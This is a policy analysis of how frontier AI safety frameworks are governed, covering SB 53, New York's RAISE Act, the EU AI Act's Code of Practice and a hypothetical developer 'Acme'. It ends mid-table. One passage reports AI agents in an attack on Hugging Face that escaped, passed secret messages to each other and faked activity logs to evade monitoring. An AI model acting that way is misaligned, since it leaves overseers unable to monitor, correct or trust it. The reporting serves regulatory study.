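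Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is an example of a developer explaining itself well. The company dropped language that implied it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. It explained its reasons in a post published with the new version, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a much longer account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic was worried about pausing while others pressed ahead. According to GovAI, it also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

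These reasons were substantive, and expert readers took them seriously. GovAI's commentators began with a rather negative view and came to largely agree with the justification, though they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explaining why. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), was more critical and treated the change as abandoning many earlier commitments. The explanation therefore produced a useful, informed public debate, but none of these readers could have made Anthropic restore the pause commitment, or even explain why it had removed the radiological and nuclear risks.

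A regulator could read the explanations instead. It could have the power to send back any that contained no specific, verifiable facts, much as Arcot and colleagues sorted British explanations without deciding whether they made business sense. It would not need the broader power to judge whether a reason was good enough, which would bring the design close to full approval. An official could check for such facts fairly quickly, and with less expertise than it takes to judge a biology test. The developer could still depart from the standard, but it would have to give critics facts they could check.

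The regulator could also use the explanations to decide which parts of the standard to make binding. For each provision, Arcot and colleagues compared the number of specific reasons for non-compliance with the number of cases in which companies gave no reason. Where the missing reasons outnumbered the specific ones, as with the requirement that at least a third of directors be non-executive, they suggested that little would be lost by making the provision compulsory. A dozen or so AI developers would be too few for statistics, but the regulator could read every explanation. If no developer could give a good reason for refusing outside tests, for example, the legislature would have a strong case for requiring them.

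### Duties to justify a change

No American frontier AI law yet has a full comply-or-explain rule. The closest is the duty in California's SB 53 to publish a justification within 30 days of any "material modification" to a framework. New York's act has largely the same duty, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

Unlike under the British rule, a developer measures the departure against its own previous framework. A company has to explain itself when it relaxes strict commitments, but never has to explain why its commitments were weak to begin with. The duty could therefore slightly discourage developers from promising much. It does make it harder to drop a promise quietly, which matters because British companies were worst at giving reasons when they stopped complying.

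The duty has other gaps. SB 53 does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) notes, so a developer has some room to treat an awkward change as minor. The law also does not specify what a justification must contain. Because a developer has up to 30 days after a change to publish the new framework and its reasons, the public may be reading a framework that has already been replaced, and the developer could release a model under the new terms in the meantime. Anthropic revised its framework about every 34 days in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a developer that used the whole 30 days would publish its reasons for one version only a few days before adopting the next.

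If the duty covers only the separate framework that Anthropic wrote with SB 53 in mind, the law would not have required the company to justify the February rewrite.

The FRONTIER Act would keep the 30-day period but close one of these gaps. It defines a material modification as a significant change, including one in how the developer assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk. It would also require the Under Secretary to issue more detailed criteria. A developer would struggle to call a new biological-weapons threshold immaterial under that definition.

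For the very largest developers, the bill would also have a qualified reader assess the explanation. The licensed verifier that assesses a developer's safeguards would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe in writing what it had done or intended to do about them. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough, which the developer would have to include in a report to the Under Secretary. This would test an explanation much better than leaving it on a website. As drafted, though, the penalties cover a developer that fails to respond or misrepresents the facts in its report, but do not clearly cover one that responds honestly and declines to make the correction.

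### What Acme would have to explain

Suppose a comply-or-explain standard defined a model as dangerous if it gives a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, compared with what the novice could do without any AI model. Acme would have to list and explain every way its threshold departs from this definition, such as not counting help that a rival's model could also have given. An outside biologist would no longer have to work out the effect of Acme's wording on their own.

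Acme might write that its threshold "better reflects the marginal risk of our models", which is a stock reason. A regulator with the power to reject such reasons could demand the evidence behind it, and Acme might adopt the standard threshold rather than defend its own in public. But if Acme explained accurately and in detail how much help rival models already give, it would have met its obligation and could keep its threshold.

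Under SB 53's actual duty, Acme would not have to explain its unreachable threshold, because the threshold was in its framework from the start. If Acme had begun with a sound threshold and later replaced it with the unreachable one, it would have to publish a justification within 30 days. By then it could already have released the model that the old threshold would have caught.

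## Codes of practice endorsed by a regulator

Under comply or explain, the people who read a developer's reasons often have no power to respond to them. An endorsed code involves a regulator, which reviews the code before companies rely on it. The law imposes a broad duty, such as assessing and reducing severe risks. Experts, companies or officials write a detailed code on how to fulfil it, and the regulator accepts the code as one way to show compliance. The regulator has to judge only one document, however many companies use it.

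The main example in AI is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which supplements the AI Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". It commits them to writing and following a safety framework.

### Four things an endorsement might mean

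Suppose a developer follows an endorsed code on biological testing exactly, and the regulator later concludes that the tests missed a serious danger. How much the code helps the developer depends on the legal effect the legislature gave it.

| Legal effect | What it does for this developer | Does the EU Code have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of compliance | The regulator must assume that the developer complied unless it can show otherwise | No, only harmonised standards do |
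| Safe harbour from penalties | The regulator cannot fine the developer, even if it proves a breach | No |
| Permitted way of showing compliance | The developer can argue that it complied because it followed the code, but the regulator can disagree | Yes |
| Mitigating factor | The developer has broken the law but may pay a smaller fine | Yes, in all likelihood |

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Article 40 of the AI Act gives a presumption of conformity to systems and models that meet one. Paragraph 4 of *Article 53* lets companies "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but only meeting the standard gives them the presumption of conformity. Article 55(2) repeats this for models with systemic risk. The Code is therefore meant to be temporary and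 to have a weaker legal effect than a standard.

Lawyers' summaries disagree on whether following a code gives a "presumption of conformity". LexisNexis says it does, while *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) correctly explains that it does not.

None of these articles creates a safe harbour either. Article 57 of the Act does create one, for companies that test a system in an official "regulatory sandbox". If they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, they are exempt from administrative fines under the Act. The Act gives no similar protection to companies that follow the Code, which suggests that the omission was deliberate.

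When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account commitments made in codes of practice, according to its text of *Article 101*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article does not specify that these commitments lower the fine. They probably would for a company that had tried to honour them, but would be very unlikely to for one that had signed the Code and knowingly ignored it.

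The European Commission also promised, in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. This makes supervision more predictable for them, but the enforcement policy is not in the Act, so the Commission could change it without amending the law.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change Articles 53, 55 and 101, so the Code has the same legal effects as before. A recital now states explicitly that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Omnibus also directs the Commission to request more standards under Article 40, but only for high-risk AI systems such as those used in medical devices, not for general-purpose models.

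The procedure for endorsing a code changed. Originally, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission could then approve it through an implementing act, which gave it "general validity within the Union". It was unclear what general validity would mean. On one reading, it would have made the Code the only acceptable way to comply, even for companies that had refused to sign.

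The Omnibus removed that power. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the legal obligations, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment. This settles an old ambiguity about the meaning of "approved" code in Articles 53 and 55, because, under the recital, companies can rely on any code assessed as adequate. The Commission also loses some leverage, because it can no longer turn a voluntary code into a general one.

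The Commission can still write binding "common rules" if companies and experts fail to finish a code or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. It is not entirely clear whether the Commission could use this power if an accepted code became outdated, because the clause is tied partly to a deadline in August 2025.

### Who wrote the Code, and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office ran the process and chose the experts, most of whom came from computer science or AI governance. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

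CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission issued its opinion on 1 August that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. The Board reached the same view. Three weeks is quick for a document of this importance, but the officials had worked with the drafters for months and knew the text well. The companies' duties under the Act began on 2 August.

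Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright obligations, but for safety frameworks it is in the same position as the full signatories.

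Meta refused to sign any of it. According to Kroet, Meta said it refused because the Code restricts innovation and Europe is going in the wrong direction on AI. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, also objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The objection about uncertainty has some merit, because a signatory takes on dozens of detailed commitments and gets neither a presumption nor a safe harbour in return. But Meta is still subject to the Act, which is vaguer than the Code, so refusing to sign probably did not make its legal position more certain.

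### What a company outside the Code must show

A company that does not follow the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code and explains how its measures satisfy the Act. It also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

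This is fairly close to comply or explain, except that a regulator reads the explanation. British shareholders could ignore a company's poor reasons for departing from the governance code. The Commission can treat poor reasons as a sign that the company is breaking the Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies for breaking it. The Code therefore affects Meta too, because officials will compare whatever Meta does with it.

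The Code's recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, recognise that a company might achieve equal or better safety more efficiently by other means, and that other companies might then adopt its approach.

### California's federal route

A provision of California's SB 53 resembles an endorsed code. The state's Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated document is "deemed in compliance" with the corresponding state duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard. This is stronger than a presumption of compliance, because the attorney general could not rebut it by showing that the developer had fallen short of the state's own rule.

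The route applies only to the section of SB 53 on reporting critical safety incidents. A developer could not use it to avoid publishing a framework or to replace its own framework with a federal one. The federal document's reporting requirements must also be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and the Office must revoke the designation if they no longer are.

In exchange, a developer that chooses this route takes on a risk, because failing to meet the federal standard then violates SB 53. California could therefore enforce federal guidance that the federal government itself cannot enforce, but only against companies that opted into it.

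A legislature could extend the same mechanism to frameworks, and developers would probably welcome having one set of requirements. But this would be riskier than using it for reporting deadlines. Officials can easily tell that 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but deciding whether a federal standard for capability thresholds is "substantially equivalent" to a state one would require the kind of technical judgment that makes full approval difficult.

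### Approved codes in British workplaces

Britain has used endorsed codes for workplace safety since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Act imposes broad duties on employers, and the regulator, now the Health and Safety Executive, approves codes of practice with a minister's consent. Departing from an approved code is not an offence in itself.

Section 17 gives these codes their force in criminal trials. Suppose a hotel ignores the approved code on legionella, a bacterium that can spread through a building's water system, and prosecutors charge it with failing to control the risk. If they prove that the hotel departed from a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the corresponding point as proved unless the hotel satisfies the court that it met the legal requirement in another way.

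The burden of proof shifts to a company that departs from the code. This differs from a presumption of conformity, which helps a company that follows a standard. The regulator tells employers that following a code is enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers, but the statute specifies only the consequences of not following it.

For AI, a rule like Britain's section 17 would have an advantage over the EU Code. A developer that departed from the code would have to produce its evidence about a model's dangers, or the court would assume a breach. The EU's demand for "alternative adequate means" goes some way towards this, but the Act does not require a court to assume a breach if the company's explanation fails, so the Commission would still have to prove one.

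The British rule works best when the code is specific, as with an instruction for hotels to check their water temperature. It would add little to a provision for "appropriate" evaluations.

British experience also shows that codes go out of date. In *Reclaiming Health and Safety for All*, a 2011 review of health and safety law for the government, risk management professor Ragnar Löfstedt recommended that the regulator review all of its approved codes. The regulator later withdrew its general code on managing health and safety and revised others, including the one on legionella. Britain had waited a long time to do this. Codes for AI developers would probably need updating sooner, because AI models change far faster than water systems.

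### Do companies write their own rules?

One objection to endorsed codes is that the companies with the most at stake will shape them. They know the technology best and can afford to send people to every meeting. In the EU process, model developers had dedicated workshops with the drafters, while most other participants could only submit written comments and attend large plenary sessions.

Companies also had a less visible influence because the Code is voluntary. It would have been an embarrassing failure if the leading developers had all refused to sign it. Drafters who knew this had a reason to leave out whatever the companies would not accept, even if nobody asked them to. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this weakened the text.

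The companies did not get everything they wanted. The independent experts drafted the code and did not need the companies' consent. The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, still called the burden on developers disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the code was stricter than the company wanted, although a company can also complain about a weak rule in the hope of getting a weaker one.

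Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations write codes on harmful material such as images of child sexual abuse. The eSafety Commissioner registers a code only if it provides appropriate safeguards for the community. A registered code then covers every company in that part of the industry, including those that did not help write it.

In June 2023 the Commissioner registered five of the eight codes the industry had submitted. Two others covered services such as private messaging and file storage. The Commissioner rejected them as too weak and later replaced them with binding standards. The remaining code, for search engines, was out of date before it could take effect, because Google and Microsoft were adding generative AI to their search products. The industry rewrote it, and the Commissioner registered the new version that September.

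So industry drafting need not produce a weak code if the regulator is willing to reject one and can write its own rules instead. The European Commission had a similar fallback, the power to issue common rules, but never had to use it. The Australian case is only partly comparable, since officials know much more about detecting known abuse images than about measuring whether a model could help build a weapon.

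### Is one review enough?

The main advantage of an endorsed code is that one careful review can serve many companies. In Britain, a single workplace safety code may guide thousands of employers whom inspectors will rarely visit. An endorsed code saves less work in frontier AI, which has far fewer companies. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15, according to the statement that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the text. A well-staffed regulator could read 15 frameworks individually.

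The saving is smaller still because the Code does not replace the companies' frameworks. The Commission has judged that the Code's requirements are the right ones, but someone still has to judge whether each company's thresholds and safeguards are good enough. The chairs evidently expected this to be a lot of work, since they supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. The Code does save officials from debating the basics with each company, such as whether a framework should define risk tiers at all.

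In AI, the more serious problem is probably that codes become outdated. The chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. In their statement, they cited OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples of the most advanced models. The Code was only 14 months old when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold.

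The drafters tried to keep the Code from becoming outdated by requiring a "state-of-the-art" framework rather than a fixed list of tests. A company that used 2025's methods on a 2027 model would be in breach even if nobody had revised the Code. This requirement is less certain than a fixed list, because the company and the AI Office may disagree about what the state of the art is.

The EU Code could become outdated, which is a reason to prefer its weak legal effect, at least for now. If an outdated code gave a developer a presumption of conformity or a safe harbour, the developer could use it to resist improvements that everyone else thought necessary. Because the EU Code gives neither, the Commission can apply the Act directly when the Code becomes outdated.

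### Acme as a signatory

If Acme signed the Code, it would have to justify its risk tiers in the framework, not just state its unreachable biological-weapons threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it would also have to apply those tiers with safety margins that allow for flaws in its tests.

A less prominent requirement might expose Acme the most. For each risk with defined tiers, a signatory must estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and give its assumptions. An honest estimate from Acme would be that it never expects to have such a model, even as its models get much better at biology. A competent official would ask why. If Acme gave a date to avoid the question, it would have to defend a forecast that its own definition contradicts.

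The Commission's endorsement of the Code would not protect the threshold, because the Commission has never approved how Acme applies the Code. Acme could argue that it had followed every measure. The Commission could reply that the tiers were not appropriate, or that, whatever the Code required, Acme had failed in its Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Commission would have to win that argument on the evidence, and Acme could release the model in the meantime.

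Refusing to sign would not help Acme much, since a gap analysis would compare its threshold with the Code's requirements. A British-style rule would put more pressure on Acme, but only if the code contained a specific threshold, such as giving a novice real help with a known biological weapon. Acme would then have to prove in court that its own threshold met the legal duty equally well, and it is hard to imagine what evidence it could offer.

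## Confidential filing with a regulator

A developer that must publish its safety framework will leave out anything that could help a thief, a rival or someone planning an attack. Under confidential filing, the developer must instead give a document to a regulator, and the public does not see it. The regulator may read the document but need not respond, and the developer can go ahead with its plans whether or not the regulator has read it.

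Filing demands much less of the regulator than approval does, because no official has to decide whether the safeguards in the document are good enough. A filing duty can still carry penalties for filing late or lying.

### Secrecy against public checking

SB 53 lets a developer redact passages on trade secrets and security, which might be the ones an expert most wants to read. For example, a biology test is easier to judge if the reader can see the questions and the model's answers, but publishing them could spread dangerous knowledge. A developer could give a regulator the unredacted passages and test materials in confidence.

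Confidentiality also makes it easier for a regulator to ask about models that a company uses only internally. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers' internal models to be more capable than the ones they sell, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. A company has commercial reasons not to announce what such a model can do. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries.

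Confidentiality makes fuller disclosure possible, but the law still has to require it, and SB 53 mostly does not. A developer that redacts its framework does not have to send the full text to anyone.

Confidential filing means that far fewer people can spot a mistake. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this and says that its safety report for the model clarified ambiguous wording in its Preparedness Framework. Anyone can read the documents in dispute. Arnold and Llerena likewise found outside experts invaluable in analysing the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the best questions came from academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors, few of whom would have had access to a confidential file.

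### What developers must file

| | Internal-use summaries (California) | Incident reports (California) | Disclosure statements (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | Names, addresses, major owners and three contacts |
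| Timing | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Within 15 days of discovery | Every two years, and after a change of ownership or another material change |
| Readers | Staff of the Office of Emergency Services with a specific need to know | The Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to ask for more | None stated | None stated | The office can make rules and consider further reporting duties |
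| What the public sees | Nothing | No individual reports; a yearly anonymised report goes to the legislature and governor from 2027 | A list of the developers that have filed |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats incident reports and internal-use summaries differently. It requires the Office to review developers' incident reports but does not require it to review the summaries. The clause that lets the Office pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government does not mention the summaries. Gluck notes that New York's office may share summaries of this kind with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena find limits on sharing confusing, because internal-use assessments are among the most likely sources of information about threats to national security, and states often lack the expertise to act on that information.

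Developers also have some control over how much they have to summarise. The duty covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use, and the law sets no minimum for what an assessment must include. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company in this position has an incentive to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. A developer whose framework commits it to regular assessments could not lawfully skip them, because it has to follow its framework, but it could still make them cursory.

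The Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for both kinds of filing. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents. The legislature exempted both kinds of filing from California's public records law, reasoning that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Officials at the Office can ask a developer for more detail, but SB 53 does not expressly require the developer to reply. The attorney general has stronger tools, such as the subpoena sent to OpenAI in September. Subpoenas are useful once officials suspect something, but a vague summary may give them no reason for suspicion.

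New York's disclosure statement contains almost nothing about safety. A privately held developer must name everyone who has held a stake of at least 5% over the past five years. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model covered by the act without a current statement, and the penalty for violating this rule is $1,000 a day. Over a full year, that comes to less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company the rule covers.

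The statement is mainly useful for administration. The office will know whom to call, and fees from the developers will pay its running costs. The office could also make the statement more substantial, since Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking power under the act as broad. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, so it has some experience of reading technical filings.

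### What has arrived so far

New York's office has received no statements under the act, because the duty to file them begins on 1 January 2027. California's duties already apply, but there appears to be no public count of the filings. The Office's first yearly report will cover incidents but not internal-use summaries. Because there are so few developers, the report may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

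In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Secrecy probably contributes to this uncertainty, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework but not whether it has sent its summaries.

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office, said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was unclear whether the attack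 met all of these conditions, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published more evidence from an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. The agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks a lot like deceiving the developer's monitoring, although someone would still have to show that it increased catastrophic risk. Snow had given the Office's view on 10 August, before this evidence came out.

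A report to the Office might not have revealed any of this. The required "short and plain statement" does not have to explain how the agents escaped or how long OpenAI took to notice. The outside investigators learned much more, even though OpenAI limited them to 18 days of events and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

In August, OpenAI asked California to go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor new models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state's recommendations followed in November and include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). A wider definition of a reportable incident would bring in more reports, but officials would still need the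 power to ask what happened.

### How often anyone checks a chemical plant's plan

Since 1999, American sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals have had to file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The requirement covers more than 10,000 sites, which must update their plans at least every five years. Each plan estimates how many people a worst-case release could reach, lists recent accidents and describes the site's prevention programme. A site does not need approval to operate under its plan, but the EPA can audit the plan and require corrections, which makes the regime stronger than SB 53's.

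The EPA's Office of Inspector General examined the programme in *EPA Can Improve Implementation of the Risk Management Program for Airborne Chemical Releases* (2009). The agency had identified 493 sites as high-risk but had not inspected or audited 296 of them (60%) in about ten years. At 151 of those 296, a worst-case accident could have affected at least 100,000 people. The inspector general also found 48 sites in five states that had reported storing large amounts of the relevant chemicals but had not filed a plan.

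These figures show that the EPA knew which sites were most dangerous but did not check most of them. It is unclear from the figures how many plans were wrong, because they cover checks rather than corrections.

Checking a plan does not protect against a hazard that the rule leaves out. In 2006 the EPA fined a fertiliser company in West, Texas, $2,300 over problems with its plan. In 2013 an explosion at the company's site killed 15 people. The plan dealt with ammonia gas, but the explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which the rule did not cover. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may have a similar gap.

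The chemical programme also offers a compromise on secrecy. In 1999 Congress restricted access to the worst-case estimates because it feared that terrorists could use them to choose targets. Members of the public can still read the estimates for up to ten sites a month in federal reading rooms, where they can take notes but not make copies. A state could let vetted biologists read AI developers' test results under similar conditions.

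California would have far fewer documents to read than the EPA. If all twelve companies in METR's comparison filed every quarter, the Office would receive 48 summaries a year. Reading them properly would take expertise more than time. The Office has at least begun to recruit experts, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works there.

### Does an unanswered filing discipline the developer?

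A filing might improve a developer's behaviour even if nobody replies to it. Employees have to look into a risk before they can write about it, and an executive may want to fix an alarming problem before describing it to the state. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers private statements, so a large developer that lied to the Office could face a fine. A filed warning could also help prove in a later lawsuit that the company knew about a danger.

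But a filing duty prompts new work only if the law specifies that work. A chemical plant has to estimate a worst-case release, whereas a Californian developer only has to summarise whatever assessment it chose to do. The prospect of a lawsuit can also backfire, because a company that worries its records could be used against it has a reason to keep them vague.

The developer must also believe that someone might read the filing. The 48 missing chemical plans suggest that some firms will not even file when nobody is checking. They are weak evidence about the sites that did file, some of which may well have become safer. But it would be hard to credit the filing for that, since the same rule also required a prevention programme.

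An unread filing therefore probably has some effect on careful developers and very little on careless ones. Random checks could change this with little extra work for the Office. If it could demand the full assessment behind one summary in ten, it would make about five demands a year, and every developer would write each summary knowing that an official might compare it with the evidence.

### Acme's confidential summary

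Acme has already published its unreachable biological-weapons threshold, so officials would learn nothing new about it if Acme filed the framework. But suppose Acme has a new model that only its own staff use, and Acme finds in testing that the model gives novices real help with a known pathogen. An employee or a thief could misuse the model, yet no one outside Acme knows what the model can do.

If Acme included the test result in its quarterly summary, an official who knew some biology could see that the framework treats a dangerous model as safe. Publication would not have revealed this, because SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer deploys it. The official could write to Acme about the problem, but Acme could ignore the letter.

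Acme would more likely report that it had assessed the model and found it below the threshold. That summary is fair but leaves out the result that matters. The official would have no express power to demand the test data and might never learn of a reason to ask the attorney general to investigate.

New York's disclosure statement would give officials the names of Acme's owners and three people to call. The office might also make a rule requiring developers to file the test results behind each threshold. Officials would then have the evidence to show that Acme's threshold was bad, but Acme would not have to change it.

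## Frameworks and model reports submitted to the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers than officials in California, who have no express power to demand the tests behind a vague summary. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice send the Office their whole safety framework and a long report on each of their most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has also been able to demand more evidence, test a model itself and start proceedings that can end in a fine. But it does not approve frameworks or reports, and a developer can release a model without waiting for a reply.

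### One model, from notice to incident report

Suppose Acme has signed the Code and plans a model called Heron. On Monday 4 January 2027 it reserves enough computing power to train Heron with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. It releases Heron in Europe on Tuesday 1 June.

The AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Developers usually know early because, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes "considerable planning" and companies allocate the computing power in advance. Acme can argue in its notice that Heron poses no systemic risk despite its size. If Acme sends no notice, the Commission can still designate Heron as a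 model with systemic risk.

The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets most of the remaining dates. Acme must confirm its framework within four weeks of its notice and at least two weeks before release. Confirmation requires only Acme's internal approvals. Acme then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

Acme must submit the model report by the day of release. It may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must give Acme's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable and describe any wider changes in risk that Heron might bring, but need not include the full test results.

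| Step | Deadline | Latest date for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after the developer crosses the threshold or learns that it will | 18 January 2027 |
| Confirm the framework | Four weeks after the notice, and at least two weeks before release | 15 February 2027 |
| Send the framework | Five business days after confirming it | 22 February 2027 |
| Send the model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | 1 June or 22 June 2027 |
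| Send an updated model report | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models | About 1 December 2027 |
| Reassess the framework | At least every 12 months after release | 1 June 2028 |

Acme can skip the six-monthly update if Heron has not changed, if Acme will release a more capable model within a month, or if Heron meets the Code's test for being as safe as an established model. But Acme must update the report earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for Heron's safety has materially weakened, for example because Heron has gained access to new tools or because a similar model has nearly caused a serious incident. If Acme changes Heron deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. Acme should send the Office any updated report or framework within five business days of confirming it, although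 the 15-day extension is also available for report updates.

The yearly reassessment covers whether the framework still suits Acme's models and whether Acme has followed it. Acme must list and explain each departure from the framework. The Code does not clearly require Acme to send this list to the Office, but Acme must keep records of its key decisions and provide them on request.

If Heron contributes to a serious incident, the time limit for Acme's first report depends on the harm. The time limit starts when Acme becomes aware of Heron's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

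| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Acme must send a further report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The first report must set out the chain of events and the final one must analyse the root cause, neither of which California requires in its "short and plain statement".

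These dates bind only developers that have signed the Code. Other developers must still notify the Commission within two weeks and report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Act does not require them to submit a framework or a model report by a fixed date.

### What a model report contains

A full report to the Office contains:

- a description of the model, including how the developer trained it, what it can do, the principles it should follow and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation);
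- a detailed justification of the claim that its risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed;
- an estimate of each systemic risk, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards;
- all relevant test results, the methods behind them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test;
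- the safety and security measures, including the limitations of the safety measures;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for using no outside evaluator;
- the developer's plans for the model over the next six months, and anything about it that changes the risks more widely, such as reasoning that humans find harder to read.

The random samples are especially useful because an official who doubts a developer's summary of a biology test can read some of the model's answers and ask for more. No American state law routinely gives officials this material.

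Acme may redact the Office's copy of the model report only where a national security law requires it. For example, an American developer that tests a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons against classified material might be unable to show European officials the results. Small and medium-sized companies may also give less detail.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU process therefore has some of the same drawbacks as confidential filing. If an official misunderstands a test, for example, an outside biologist who could correct the mistake may never see the test.

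### Why receiving a report is not approving it

The Office does not have to reply at any point in this sequence. Acme decides whether Heron's risks are acceptable, and it can release Heron on the day it sends the report, without waiting for a reply. If Acme uses the 15-day extension, the Office will have Acme's argument on release day but not most of the evidence for it.

The Office's only decision about timing is whether to deny Acme the extension, which it can do by finding that Acme is not acting in good faith. Acme would then have to send the full report by release, but it still would not have to wait for anyone to read it.

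The Office's silence does not protect Acme either, and the Code gives the developer no safe harbour. The Office could read Heron's report in June, raise no objection, and open a case in December. Under full approval, a developer could at least point to the regulator's earlier approval.

The early notice and framework give the Office time to raise problems before release. In Heron's case, officials would have the framework for more than three months beforehand. They would have less time if a developer already had a framework and trained its next model quickly.

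### What the Office can do afterwards

*Article 88, EU AI Act* gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce these duties and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act.

| Article | Power | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
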